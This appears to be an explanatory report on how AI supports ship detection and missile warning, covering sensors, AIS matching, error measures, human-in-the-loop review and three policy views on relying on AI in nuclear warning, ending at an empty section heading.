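# Reliability and human review in AI-supported maritime surveillance and missile warning

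## How ships and missile launches are detected and reported

Maritime surveillance finds and identifies vessels. It supports what navies and coastguards call maritime domain awareness, which means knowing what is happening at sea that could affect security, safety, the economy or the environment. Missile warning means detecting a launch, working out what kind of missile it is and where it is heading, and telling those who must respond. In both tasks, sensors collect signals, software sorts them, analysts or officers interpret the result, and a commander decides what to do. Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to find ships in satellite images, and they are seeking AI tools to interpret missile-warning data. Governments publish how many warning satellites they operate but keep secret most figures on the satellites' error rates.

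### Finding and identifying a ship

US authorities have to monitor over 95,000 miles of coastline and 3.4 million square nautical miles of water, according to RAND, a research organisation that studied the problem for the Department of Homeland Security. No single sensor can cover an area that large and identify each ship in it.

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers on other ships, on the coast and on satellites pick up the signals. International rules require AIS on larger merchant ships and on passenger ships, mainly to prevent collisions. RAND considers the broadcasts often unreliable because some vessels have no duty to transmit and others deliberately do not cooperate. The rules do not cover many fishing boats and small craft, and warships often stay silent. Crews can also switch the transmitter off,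 enter another ship's identity or feed in a false position.

Coastal radar can detect ships by day or night without their cooperation. It sends out radio pulses and uses the timing and direction of the echoes to locate whatever reflected them. The operator sees a ship as a moving dot, with nothing to identify it. The curve of the Earth hides most ships beyond a few tens of kilometres, and echoes from waves can mask the weak echo of a small wooden or fibreglass boat.

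Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image ships on the open ocean, at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends radar pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from along its path as though one very long antenna had received them. The image is sharp enough to show a ship as a bright mark on a darker sea. However, a satellite soon moves out of range of the area, and the next image may come hours or days later. Oil platforms, wind turbines, icebergs and rocks also appear as bright marks, and rough water can hide small boats.

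Optical cameras record colour, hull shape and deck layout, so they are usually the best satellite sensors for telling one type of ship from another, but they cannot see through cloud or in darkness. Radio-detection satellites pick up signals such as those from a ship's navigation radar, and software compares the signal at several receivers to estimate where it came from. This can reveal a ship whose crew has switched off AIS but left the radar running. The satellites cannot detect a ship that transmits nothing, and an analyst must still match each located signal to a particular ship.

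In an invented example, a SAR satellite images a stretch of sea at two in the morning. A detection program marks a bright spot and records its coordinates, an estimated length of 60 metres and a score for how closely it resembles a ship. Another program calculates where every ship with a recent AIS broadcast should have been when the image was taken. None was close to the spot, so the contact becomes an unmatched vessel, meaning a ship that a sensor has detected but that matches no AIS broadcast. Many people call this a "dark vessel", though the ship may not be doing anything illegal. Its crew may have no duty to transmit, or the receivers may have lost its signal in crowded waters.

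An analyst then tries to identify the ship. AIS records show a fishing vessel of about the right length that stopped transmitting three hours earlier, 50 kilometres away. It could have reached the location of the bright spot by travelling at a steady nine knots. A radio-detection satellite has also located a navigation radar nearby. Combining such data into one track, picture or assessment is called *fusion*. The result can be wrong, because the fishing vessel and the bright spot may be different ships. The analyst may therefore ask for an optical image after sunrise, or for a patrol aircraft, before sending the commander a report that gives position, time, probable identity and remaining doubts. The commander can hail the ship by radio, send a patrol or leave it alone.

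More sensors would shrink the blind spots, but someone has to process the data they collect. RAND warns that the volume of data makes it hard for the department to process it across separate analytic systems and act in time. The practical reason for automation at sea is to reduce that difficulty.

### Following a missile from launch to assessment

Infrared sensors on satellites detect a rocket by its booster's hot plume, which stands out against the background of the Earth, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress. The satellites of the Defense Support Program, the oldest US system of this kind, spun to scan the Earth about six times a minute, or roughly every ten seconds, according to Rabie (2026), in *Space Force Just Retired the Satellites That Watched for World War III*. A hot spot in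 a single scan is weak evidence of a launch, because it could be a fire. If it climbs and accelerates from scan to scan, it is probably a rocket.

Software combines repeated detections into a track. GAO reports that on the low-orbit satellites the Pentagon is now building, an onboard processor will search the raw images for possible missiles and form two-dimensional tracks, each containing the object's position, its motion across the field of view and its brightness. The processor will then convert the track into a standard message and transmit it to the ground. The track has only two dimensions because one camera can measure direction but not distance. A second satellite with a different line of sight makes it possible to calculate the distance.

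Analysts and their software identify a missile's type by comparing the brightness of its plume, the length of its burn and the timing of its rocket stages with records of known missiles. A computer predicts the impact point from the missile's position and velocity when its engines stop, because gravity governs most of the flight from then on. The prediction is sensitive to small errors. For a missile of intercontinental range, an error of one metre per second in speed can move the impact point by several kilometres. Early in the burn, the system can give little more than a general direction.

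This method works best for missiles that follow a ballistic path, like a thrown stone. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre within the atmosphere, which makes the projection unreliable. GAO states that current US warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track them.

Once the engines stop, the bright plume disappears, and ground radars take over as soon as the missile or its warheads rise above their horizon. The radars measure distance directly, help operators count the objects and sharpen the predicted impact point. They also provide a check on the satellites, because they detect reflected radio waves while the satellites' infrared sensors detect heat. Sunlight reflected from high cloud can look like a plume to an infrared sensor, and a harmless object in orbit can look like a warhead to a radar. Few natural events or equipment faults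 would cause both false detections at the same time and in the same place.

The US military term for such a pairing is "dual phenomenology". *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that General Douglass Schiess, the head of the Space Force, used the term when he described combining radar aircraft with satellites to track aircraft. In an invented example, if a satellite system and a radar system each reported a false attack on one day in 1,000, and their faults were wholly independent, both would do so on the same day once in a million days. A shared computer or communications line would weaken that protection, as would replacing the radar with a second infrared satellite, which has many of the same weaknesses as the first.

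Officers begin their assessment before the radar data arrive. They check whether the sensors are working and whether the launch matches an announced test or a space flight. They also consider whether the number of missiles and the political situation fit an attack. In North America, NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, makes this judgement and passes it to national leaders. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated: the technology detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the information and assess the threat. The same early-warning satellites also warn troops abroad of shorter-range attacks. *Distinguished Defense Support Program Satellite Retires From USSF* (Combs, 2023) distinguishes this "theater" warning from "strategic" warning.

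The measured times of US systems are secret, but rough public figures are available for a generic missile. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. Satellites can report it within the first minute or two, once it has climbed above any cloud. Its engines stop after three to five minutes, and by then its type and target area are becoming clear. Radar confirmation may come 10 to 15 minutes after launch, depending on the flight path and the radar's position. That leaves about 15 minutes for officers to finish their assessment, leaders to confer and decide, and any order to reach the forces that must carry it out. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may fly for only 10 to 15 minutes, so waiting for radar confirmation could use up most of the time for a decision.

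### The US warning satellites in late 2026

The United States retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. They took part in a US Space Command exercise and then moved to a graveyard orbit, away from working spacecraft, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 1 October 2026). The programme launched its first satellite in 1970 and its 23rd and last in 2007. Over that time, Rabie notes, the number of infrared detectors on each satellite rose from 2,000 to 6,000, and working life from one year to more than 12.

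The retirement probably removes little warning capacity by itself, because a newer system already provided most of it. The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and watches one region continuously. The sixth became operational in 2023, according to *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary* (Sodders, 2026), an official Space Force account. Four more sensors are on satellites whose highly elliptical orbits keep them over the polar regions for long periods. 林 (2026), in *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, nevertheless warns of a possible gap in capability because the next generation of satellites is delayed.

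SBIRS's successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, is to have four satellites that are more sensitive to fast and dim missiles. The Space Force planned to launch the first in late 2025 but postponed it to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). The satellite has been ready since January 2026, Sodders writes. In February a booster fault grounded the Vulcan rocket, and by October the Space Force had moved a next-generation warning satellite to a Falcon Heavy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). Rabie expects that launches could begin within a year, while 林, relaying a report from the Arms Control Association, gives 2029 as the latest date. In its 2027 budget, the Space Force has also proposed cancelling the polar satellites and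 relying on satellites in low orbit instead.

The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body, plans a large change of design, with at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. Some would track missiles and others would relay data, and the agency would replace each after about five years. An enemy would do much less damage by destroying one of these than by destroying one of today's few high satellites. But a low satellite can watch a given place for only about 10 minutes, so satellites must keep handing tracks over to one another. Its speed relative to the ground also makes it harder for software to separate a missile from the background. GAO found that the agency had overestimated the readiness of some critical technology, and that the military commands that will use the system knew too little about what it would deliver and when. By mid-July 2026 the agency had 63 satellites from its first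 operational batch in orbit, including data relays, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026).

Some of the new satellites will have wide-view sensors that search for launches unprompted. Others will have narrower sensors that track more accurately but need a cue telling them where to look. If the wide-view sensor misses a missile, the narrower one may never turn towards it. With more satellites and more handovers between them, software will make more decisions before any officer sees a message.

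### Three kinds of automation

People use the word AI for at least three technologies in these chains, and good results from one are poor evidence about the others.

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. Engineers write the conditions for an alert themselves, such as a heat source that exceeds a set brightness and climbs through several scans, or a ship near a protected reef that stops broadcasting for six hours. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace the rule that produced an alert. These systems fail when they encounter events their designers did not foresee.

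A trained image detector learns to recognise ships from labelled images rather than from a hand-written description. Developers show a neural network thousands of these images and adjust its internal values until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the detector draws a box around each likely ship and attaches a score. It can find patterns that nobody could easily write down as rules, but it may fail on sea ice, wave patterns or ship types that were rare in its training images. Similar methods work on other kinds of data. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that used features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks.

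Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations. An analyst might use one to summarise 40 ship reports or draft a message to a commander. A chatbot can leave out an important uncertainty or state something false in fluent prose, and a small change in the question may change the answer. Its summaries are also harder to evaluate than the output of an image detector, which developers can score against photographs in which people have already marked every ship. A free-text summary has no comparable set of correct answers, and checking it may take as long as writing it.

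A single product may combine a detector that finds the ship, a rule that compares it with AIS records and a chatbot that writes the report. The commander who reads the report then needs its provenance, the record of which sensors, documents, models and people produced the conclusion.

### Counting errors and placing the human

In an invented example, a detector examines 1,100 objects in five days of SAR images. Of these, 100 are ships and 1,000 are harmless objects such as rocks and platforms. The detector raises 90 alerts, 80 of them for real ships.

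| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of real targets that the system detects | 80 of 100 ships, or 80% |
| Precision | The share of the system's alerts that are correct | 80 of 90 alerts, or 89% |
| False alarm rate | How often the system raises an alert when there is no target, per harmless case or per unit of time | 10 of 1,000 harmless objects, or 1%; also two false alarms a day |
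| Base rate | How common the real target is among everything the system examines | 100 of 1,100 objects, or 9% |

The two versions of the false alarm rate can give very different impressions. A system with a rate of 1% per harmless case would raise 10,000 false alarms a day if it examined a million harmless objects a day. Raising recall also usually lowers precision. An operator who lowers the score needed for an alert will usually detect more ships but also mistake more rocks for ships. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls when real targets become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

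The harm an error does depends partly on whether a person can stop it. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the action. For example, a patrol aircraft stays on the ground until the watch officer accepts the alert. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. For example, an alert goes to every ship in the area after 60 seconds unless the supervisor cancels it. The difference matters most when the person is busy or absent, because the aircraft then stays on the ground but the alert still goes out.

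The two tasks differ most in the time available for that check. Ships are slow, so an analyst who doubts a contact can often order another image or send an aircraft, although this takes hours and fuel. A missile-warning crew has only minutes to check a warning, using radar and perhaps a few more satellite scans. The tasks also differ in how well they can be tested. Ships are plentiful, so developers can test a detector on thousands of real examples. Missile-warning crews can also learn from real launches, including tests, space flights and the Iraqi missiles that US satellites detected in 1991. But nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States, so there is no record of how the whole warning chain performs in the event it was designed for.

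## Three views on how far to rely on AI

Officials, officers and researchers must decide how far to rely on AI while much of the evidence is missing or secret. Their published positions fall roughly into three groups. Supporters of wider use would give AI more of the analysis, because sensors produce more data than people can work through in the time available. Supporters of limits would restrict AI to narrow tasks and protect decision-makers' time and judgement, above all in decisions about nuclear weapons. Supporters of joint testing would trust neither the software nor the person checking it until someone has tested the two together.

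The groups overlap. For example, a general who wants automated missile defence may firmly oppose automating a nuclear launch. The arguments mostly appear in speeches, interviews and essays, which contain reasons and examples but almost no measured error rates.

### Giving AI more of the analysis

Golden Dome is the US programme to defend the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. It would join sensors in space, several kinds of interceptor and one command-and-control system. On 23 April 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, described the goal as a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). At the same event Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the programme's open design would let it draw on American innovation, including AI. Major General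 Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, has argued that regional defence must move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed. He wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

Guetlein gave a fuller account of the human role on 14 September 2026, saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and explain why its designers want this flexibility. An interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it within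 range. In a large attack, the system would have to match hundreds of missiles with interceptors, leave some missiles for later layers of the defence and reject decoys and debris.

Suppose an enemy launches 300 missiles at once, and they must be intercepted during the three minutes that their engines burn. A single officer approving every interception would have 0.6 seconds per missile, and thirty officers sharing the work would each have 18 seconds per missile. Both times would be shorter still, because the satellites need time to detect the launches and the interceptors need time to arrive.

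This kind of automation does not require AI, since engineers could write fixed rules for assigning interceptors. But senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

The Navy's argument is more about the commander's workload. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who leads Naval Information Forces, spoke on 20 April 2026 about bringing AI into the Navy's operations centres. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports that he predicted a "powerful human-machine team" that would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend what to do. In his account, the commander still makes the hard decisions, but "at the speed of war".

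Colonel John Ohlund of the US Air Force would also have computers prepare options. Air battle managers have no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, he explains, so they gather the information and prepare the choices for a general who does. "We want the computers to do that work," he told reporters when discussing an experiment in Las Vegas, because software could consider every possible combination and give the right commander "the highest quality menu of decisions". Siegel's *In the Seat* describes the experiment, in which Space Force personnel worked beside Air Force battle managers for the first time.

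Human error strengthens the case for wider use. Analysts tire, overlook things late in a shift and may judge the same image differently on different days. A tool that makes mistakes can still be worth having if an unaided analyst would make more. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe two recent failures with people in charge. In December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Personnel detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Better software might have told the two drones apart in Jordan, but it could not have given anyone at Langley-Eustis the authority to act.

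Supporters of wider use apply much of this reasoning to nuclear warning as well. Chris McGuire, formerly the US State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout" the US nuclear command, control and communications complex. He expects it to greatly benefit early warning and detection, but insists that the decision to use a nuclear weapon must stay with the president. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

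### Keeping AI to limited tasks

Supporters of limits also see uses for AI. In November 2026 Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, listed several in missile warning. Software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is already seeking tools to do this. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. It could also look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument, which would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

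Agahi's doubts begin with deciding whether a detected launch is a threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack. Suppose a missile rises from a known test range during a crisis. For the first minute, its track fits both a test and an attack, and only the wider situation can suggest which is more likely. If software reported only "high threat", the officer on duty might never learn that the track also fit a test. Agahi warns that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions in this way, without accounting for important information or uncertainties.

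Agahi cites a school strike in a conventional war as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The example concerns the choice of targets, so it applies to missile warning only by analogy.

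More accurate software would address part of Agahi's concern, but it would not satisfy Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security policy. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 2 October, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that leaders can make catastrophic decisions even when their information is correct. They base much of this argument on "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of people who suffer.

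*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) illustrates this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further deaths among American troops. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 31.6% of them preferred it to continuing the war. Another group read that it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many, and 27.6% still preferred it, a drop of only four percentage points.

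The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the one that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked more acceptable next to the larger one. The participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and no AI was involved, so the experiment cannot show how a trained commander would respond to software. But it does suggest a problem with Ohlund's menu of decisions, because whoever or whatever draws up the menu can change the choice even if every figure on it is right.

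Slovic and Lin see AI as adding to the pressure on leaders to act. Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them, and some will be false or lack context. In a hypothetical exercise they describe, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried, uncertain official then has to interpret the movement. Slovic and Lin want institutions to adopt safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses, even under this added pressure.

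Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, is more concerned about the loss of human control. He spoke on 14 July 2026 at an assembly of Nobel laureates in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. The text of his remarks, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), acknowledges that AI attracts commanders because it can process more information more quickly. But Kimball objects that the extra speed may weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. He quoted the current head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission.

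Two months later, Kimball (2026) added in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account.

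Supporters of limits object to speed only at some stages. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it could extend the time for a decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly recommends using AI to create more time for accurate decisions. Suppose software let a warning crew finish its analysis three minutes sooner. Leaders could ease the pressure by spending those minutes waiting for radar confirmation, but the pressure would stay the same if military planners shortened the response deadline by three minutes. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, whom the Heritage Foundation quotes, accepted in 2025 that AI might have some stabilising effects, but judged that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launching, would probably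 outweigh the benefits.

### Testing the machine and the reviewer together

The case for joint testing combines two arguments that usually appear separately. One is that software can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. The other is that a reviewer may have no chance to correct the failure because the software has already determined what the reviewer sees.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness, which engineers call brittleness, in AI that helps to select targets or advises on the use of lethal force. A brittle system's performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those in its training data, sometimes in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. Testing can make this worse. Suppose developers train a model on many landscapes but test it only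 in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test. The model may then fit Europe closely but perform badly in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. Performance can also decline after the system enters service, without its operators noticing.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that trusting the output too much makes such failures harder to detect. They also distrust reassuring labels such as "human in the loop", because the same armed drone may wait for a person's authorisation on one mission and carry out the attack under AI control on another. They want regulators to judge systems by their behaviour and AI researchers to help write the standards for validation.

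In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, distinguishes two ways a human reviewer can fail. With automation bias, as Talbert uses the term, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already removed the alternatives, so the commander sees only one target to approve. Telling the commander to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but it cannot restore options the commander never saw.

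Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise. An AI system was monitoring cameras at a hotel when a role-player left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. The system worked as designed, but it ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches from other cameras, so the analyst did not see it at first. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, the analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not proof, but it shows how a capable reviewer can depend on an independent clue to notice that something is missing.

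Testing the software and the reviewer separately can mislead. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a detector finds 900 of 1,000 ships in a set of images, and an analyst searching the same images without help finds 950. If both searched every image and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only about 5 ships. But if the analyst looked only at the detector's alerts and recognised 95% of the ships shown, together they would report 855 ships, fewer than either found alone. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so only a test of the detector and analyst working together would reveal the difference.

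Talbert's own remedies are changes to design and military doctrine. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack. The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the score does not influence that judgement. Before a strike, the decision-maker should explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. Doctrine should also require the software to show competing explanations. Talbert concedes that these measures take time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality. Supporters of joint testing see that concession as a reason to measure whether each safeguard works with real crews at realistic speed.

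Gopalaswamy and Dant, who argue for Golden Dome, reach a related conclusion. Guetlein's sliding scale of automation leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what the system should do with a track that could be either a launch or debris. They offer Israel's Home Front Command as an example to follow. There, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds and without human approval, under rules that officials wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched Golden Dome's contract awards for a rule connecting sensors to interceptors, a model to rehearse that rule or a test to prove it, and found none. They want the rules written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them.

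### What all three accept

Supporters of all three positions accept that sensors now produce more data than people can examine unaided, and that software should do some of the sorting. Agahi expects analysts to struggle with the volume in a crisis, and the case for wider use starts from the same concern. Talbert wants AI to speed up the work wherever machines outperform people, as long as people keep control of lethal decisions.

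There is also wide agreement that a person must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls this a "loose consensus", and McGuire and Cotton agree with it. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop, and in 2024 China joined it in a simpler statement.

This agreement concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The agreement does not cover most of that work, or the search for ships. Even in a nuclear crisis, software could select the evidence and draft the options before the president decides whether to launch.

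Guetlein and Talbert also agree that some defensive reactions must happen too fast for a person to approve each one. In missile defence, for example, Talbert says machines may have to act first and some safeguards must be relaxed, but he would keep deliberate and strategic strikes slow. Agahi, Kimball, and Slovic and Lin are mainly concerned with nuclear decisions, where an unnecessary response could be far worse than a wasted interceptor.

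### The questions that divide them

The case for wider use depends heavily on whether AI lowers error rates. Guetlein, Piper and Vernazza speak mainly about speed, but faster analysis can contain just as many errors. A fair comparison would give analysts the same workload with and without the software, then count both missed targets and false alarms. Fewer errors with the software would strengthen the case for wider use, but would not be enough to persuade Slovic and Lin, who expect people to misjudge accurate information too.

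A second disagreement is about whether testing can prove that AI is reliable. Developers have no real nuclear attack to learn from, so they have to rely on substitutes such as simulations, exercises and test launches. Anyone who takes brittleness seriously will doubt that these can establish reliability in a real attack, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gaps between performance in exercises and in combat among the known risks. If testing cannot prove reliability, supporters of limits have a stronger reason to restrict AI in nuclear warning, whatever its record elsewhere.

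Several AI services may also seem to corroborate one another. Agahi hopes that combining launch analysis with other sensor and intelligence data will help operators tell attacks from false alarms. Whether it does depends on how independent the sources are. Three programs trained on the same images may make the same mistake, and a chatbot's summary of their reports adds no new observations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a nuclear decision as the product of many interdependent systems and calls for urgently assessing AI's effects across them.

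All sides rely to some extent on human reviewers, but they disagree about how many errors those reviewers catch. Guetlein's peacetime arrangement puts a person in the loop for everything. Kimball fears that people under stress will defer to the machine, and Talbert fears that they will never see the alternatives. Commanders can safely use less reliable software if reviewers catch most errors, but if reviewers catch few, adding a person may do little more than give commanders someone to blame for mistakes.

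The last disagreement is about which safeguards should be binding, and on whom. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, with regular reports and independent audits. The laureates' assembly went further and called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Talbert would write the safeguards into doctrine, training and the evaluation of officers, while Gopalaswamy and Dant would have the government specify them as a requirement for contractors. Guetlein's plan relies on being able to increase automation as an attack develops, and a rule that fixed the human role at its peacetime level would prevent that.

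## How well AI finds and identifies ships

In tests reported in 2026, AI systems found between 76% and 99% of the vessels they were meant to find. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tests used different sensors, waters and definitions of a correct answer. All of the results come from research or civilian systems, not fielded military ones. Most measure only whether the software detected a ship. Published results are weaker for identifying the type of ship, and no sensor alone can show whether a ship is breaking the law.

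### From a radar image to an AIS match

Much civilian ship detection starts with Sentinel-1, a group of European radar satellites whose images are free to use. Each pixel covers about 10 metres of sea. The raw image looks grainy because echoes from many small waves within a pixel strengthen or cancel one another. Software reduces this grain, called speckle, by pulling unusually bright or dark pixels towards the average of their neighbours. It also masks out the land.

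A detector then searches the water for bright spots. The older method, constant false alarm rate detection, compares each pixel with the sea around it and flags the pixel if it is brighter by a set margin. The margin grows where the sea is rough, which keeps the rate of false alarms from waves roughly steady, but a small boat there may go undetected. Newer detectors are neural networks, which score each likely ship.

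The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports only the marks that score above it. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a ship only if developers have calibrated the scores by adjusting them to fit real results. Sharma (2026) recommends a simple calibration method in *Dark VesselNet*, a research design for finding unmatched vessels. If *z* is the detector's raw output, the stated probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), and developers choose *T* by comparing these probabilities with known answers. A raw output of 2 becomes 88% if *T* is 1, but 73% if *T* is 2. Where there is too little data to choose *T*, Sharma would show users only "low", "medium" or "high" evidence.

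The next step is to compare each detection with AIS. Ships rarely report their position at the exact moment a satellite takes an image, so software estimates where they were at that moment. In an invented example, a ship reports its position at 01:52 and again at 02:06, when it is four kilometres further on. The satellite takes its image at 02:00, eight minutes into the 14-minute gap, so the ship should be about 2.3 kilometres along the line between the two positions. Its implied speed is a little over nine knots, which is plausible.

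Sharma's scoring rule then compares the ship's estimated position, heading and length with those of the mark in the image:

match score = −α × distance − β × difference in heading − γ × difference in length

The designers set the weights α, β and γ. For example, they might deduct one point for every 100 metres of distance, every 10 degrees of heading and every 10 metres of length. A ship 300 metres from the mark, 10 degrees off its heading and 5 metres too short would then score −4.5. A second ship 400 metres away, with the right heading and the same difference in length, would also score −4.5. Sharma would have the software report both candidates instead of choosing one. If no ship reaches the minimum score, the detection counts as an unmatched vessel.

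The number of unmatched vessels depends partly on the matching rule. A strict rule may leave a broadcasting ship unmatched, and a loose one may attach a passing ship's identity to the wrong mark. The rule has to allow some distance between a ship's reported position and its mark, because a ship's movement can shift where it appears in a radar image by hundreds of metres. Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, took the AIS report closest in time to each image, up to 20 minutes away, and looked for the nearest bright point within 500 metres. A ship at 15 knots covers that distance in just over a minute, so an old report can easily lead to the wrong mark or to none.

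Finally, software may estimate a ship's type and look for unusual behaviour, such as a long gap in AIS broadcasts or a meeting with another ship far from port. Many of these checks can be simple rules. For example, if a fishing boat's broadcasts stop and resume four hours later from 200 kilometres away, the boat would have had to average 27 knots. Few fishing boats can do that, so one of the positions may be false, or two vessels may be using the same identity.

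### Five claims about one bright mark

Each step supports a stronger claim about the same mark and requires evidence that the previous step did not. Sharma therefore keeps the labels separate and does not allow the software to label activity as confirmed illegal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A mark brighter than the sea around it | A wave, a wake, a buoy or a rock |
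| Vessel | A size and setting that fit a ship | An oil platform or a wind turbine |
| Unmatched vessel | No plausible AIS track under a stated matching rule | No duty to broadcast, poor reception or a matching error |
| Suspicious vessel | Behaviour that ordinary causes explain poorly | Engine trouble, bad weather or a lawful transfer of cargo |
| Illegal activity | The law that applies there, what the crew did and whether they had permission | A licence or exemption that the sensors cannot show |

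In a hypothetical example, a program reports 100 unmatched vessels. Ten are platforms or waves, and another 15 are ships that were broadcasting but that the software failed to match. Of the remaining 75, 60 are small boats with no duty to broadcast and 15 are worth investigating. Investigators eventually prove an offence in three cases. The program correctly detected a vessel in 90% of its reports and correctly identified a vessel that was not broadcasting in 75%, while 3% led to a proven offence.

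A case in Panama shows the kind of evidence needed to support a claim of illegal fishing. In January 2025, according to a sponsored article in Grist, vessel tracking and satellite analysis revealed that 14 longline fishing vessels had operated over three months in the Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area where fishing is prohibited. The analysis came from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps activity at sea, and the AI research institute Ai2. It helped Panamanian authorities build cases against several vessels, which led to the largest seizure for illegal fishing in the country's marine protected areas. The authorities had a fishing ban, a known boundary and months of recorded activity to rely on, which is much more evidence than a single unmatched mark in one image.

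### Counting the ships that nobody tracks

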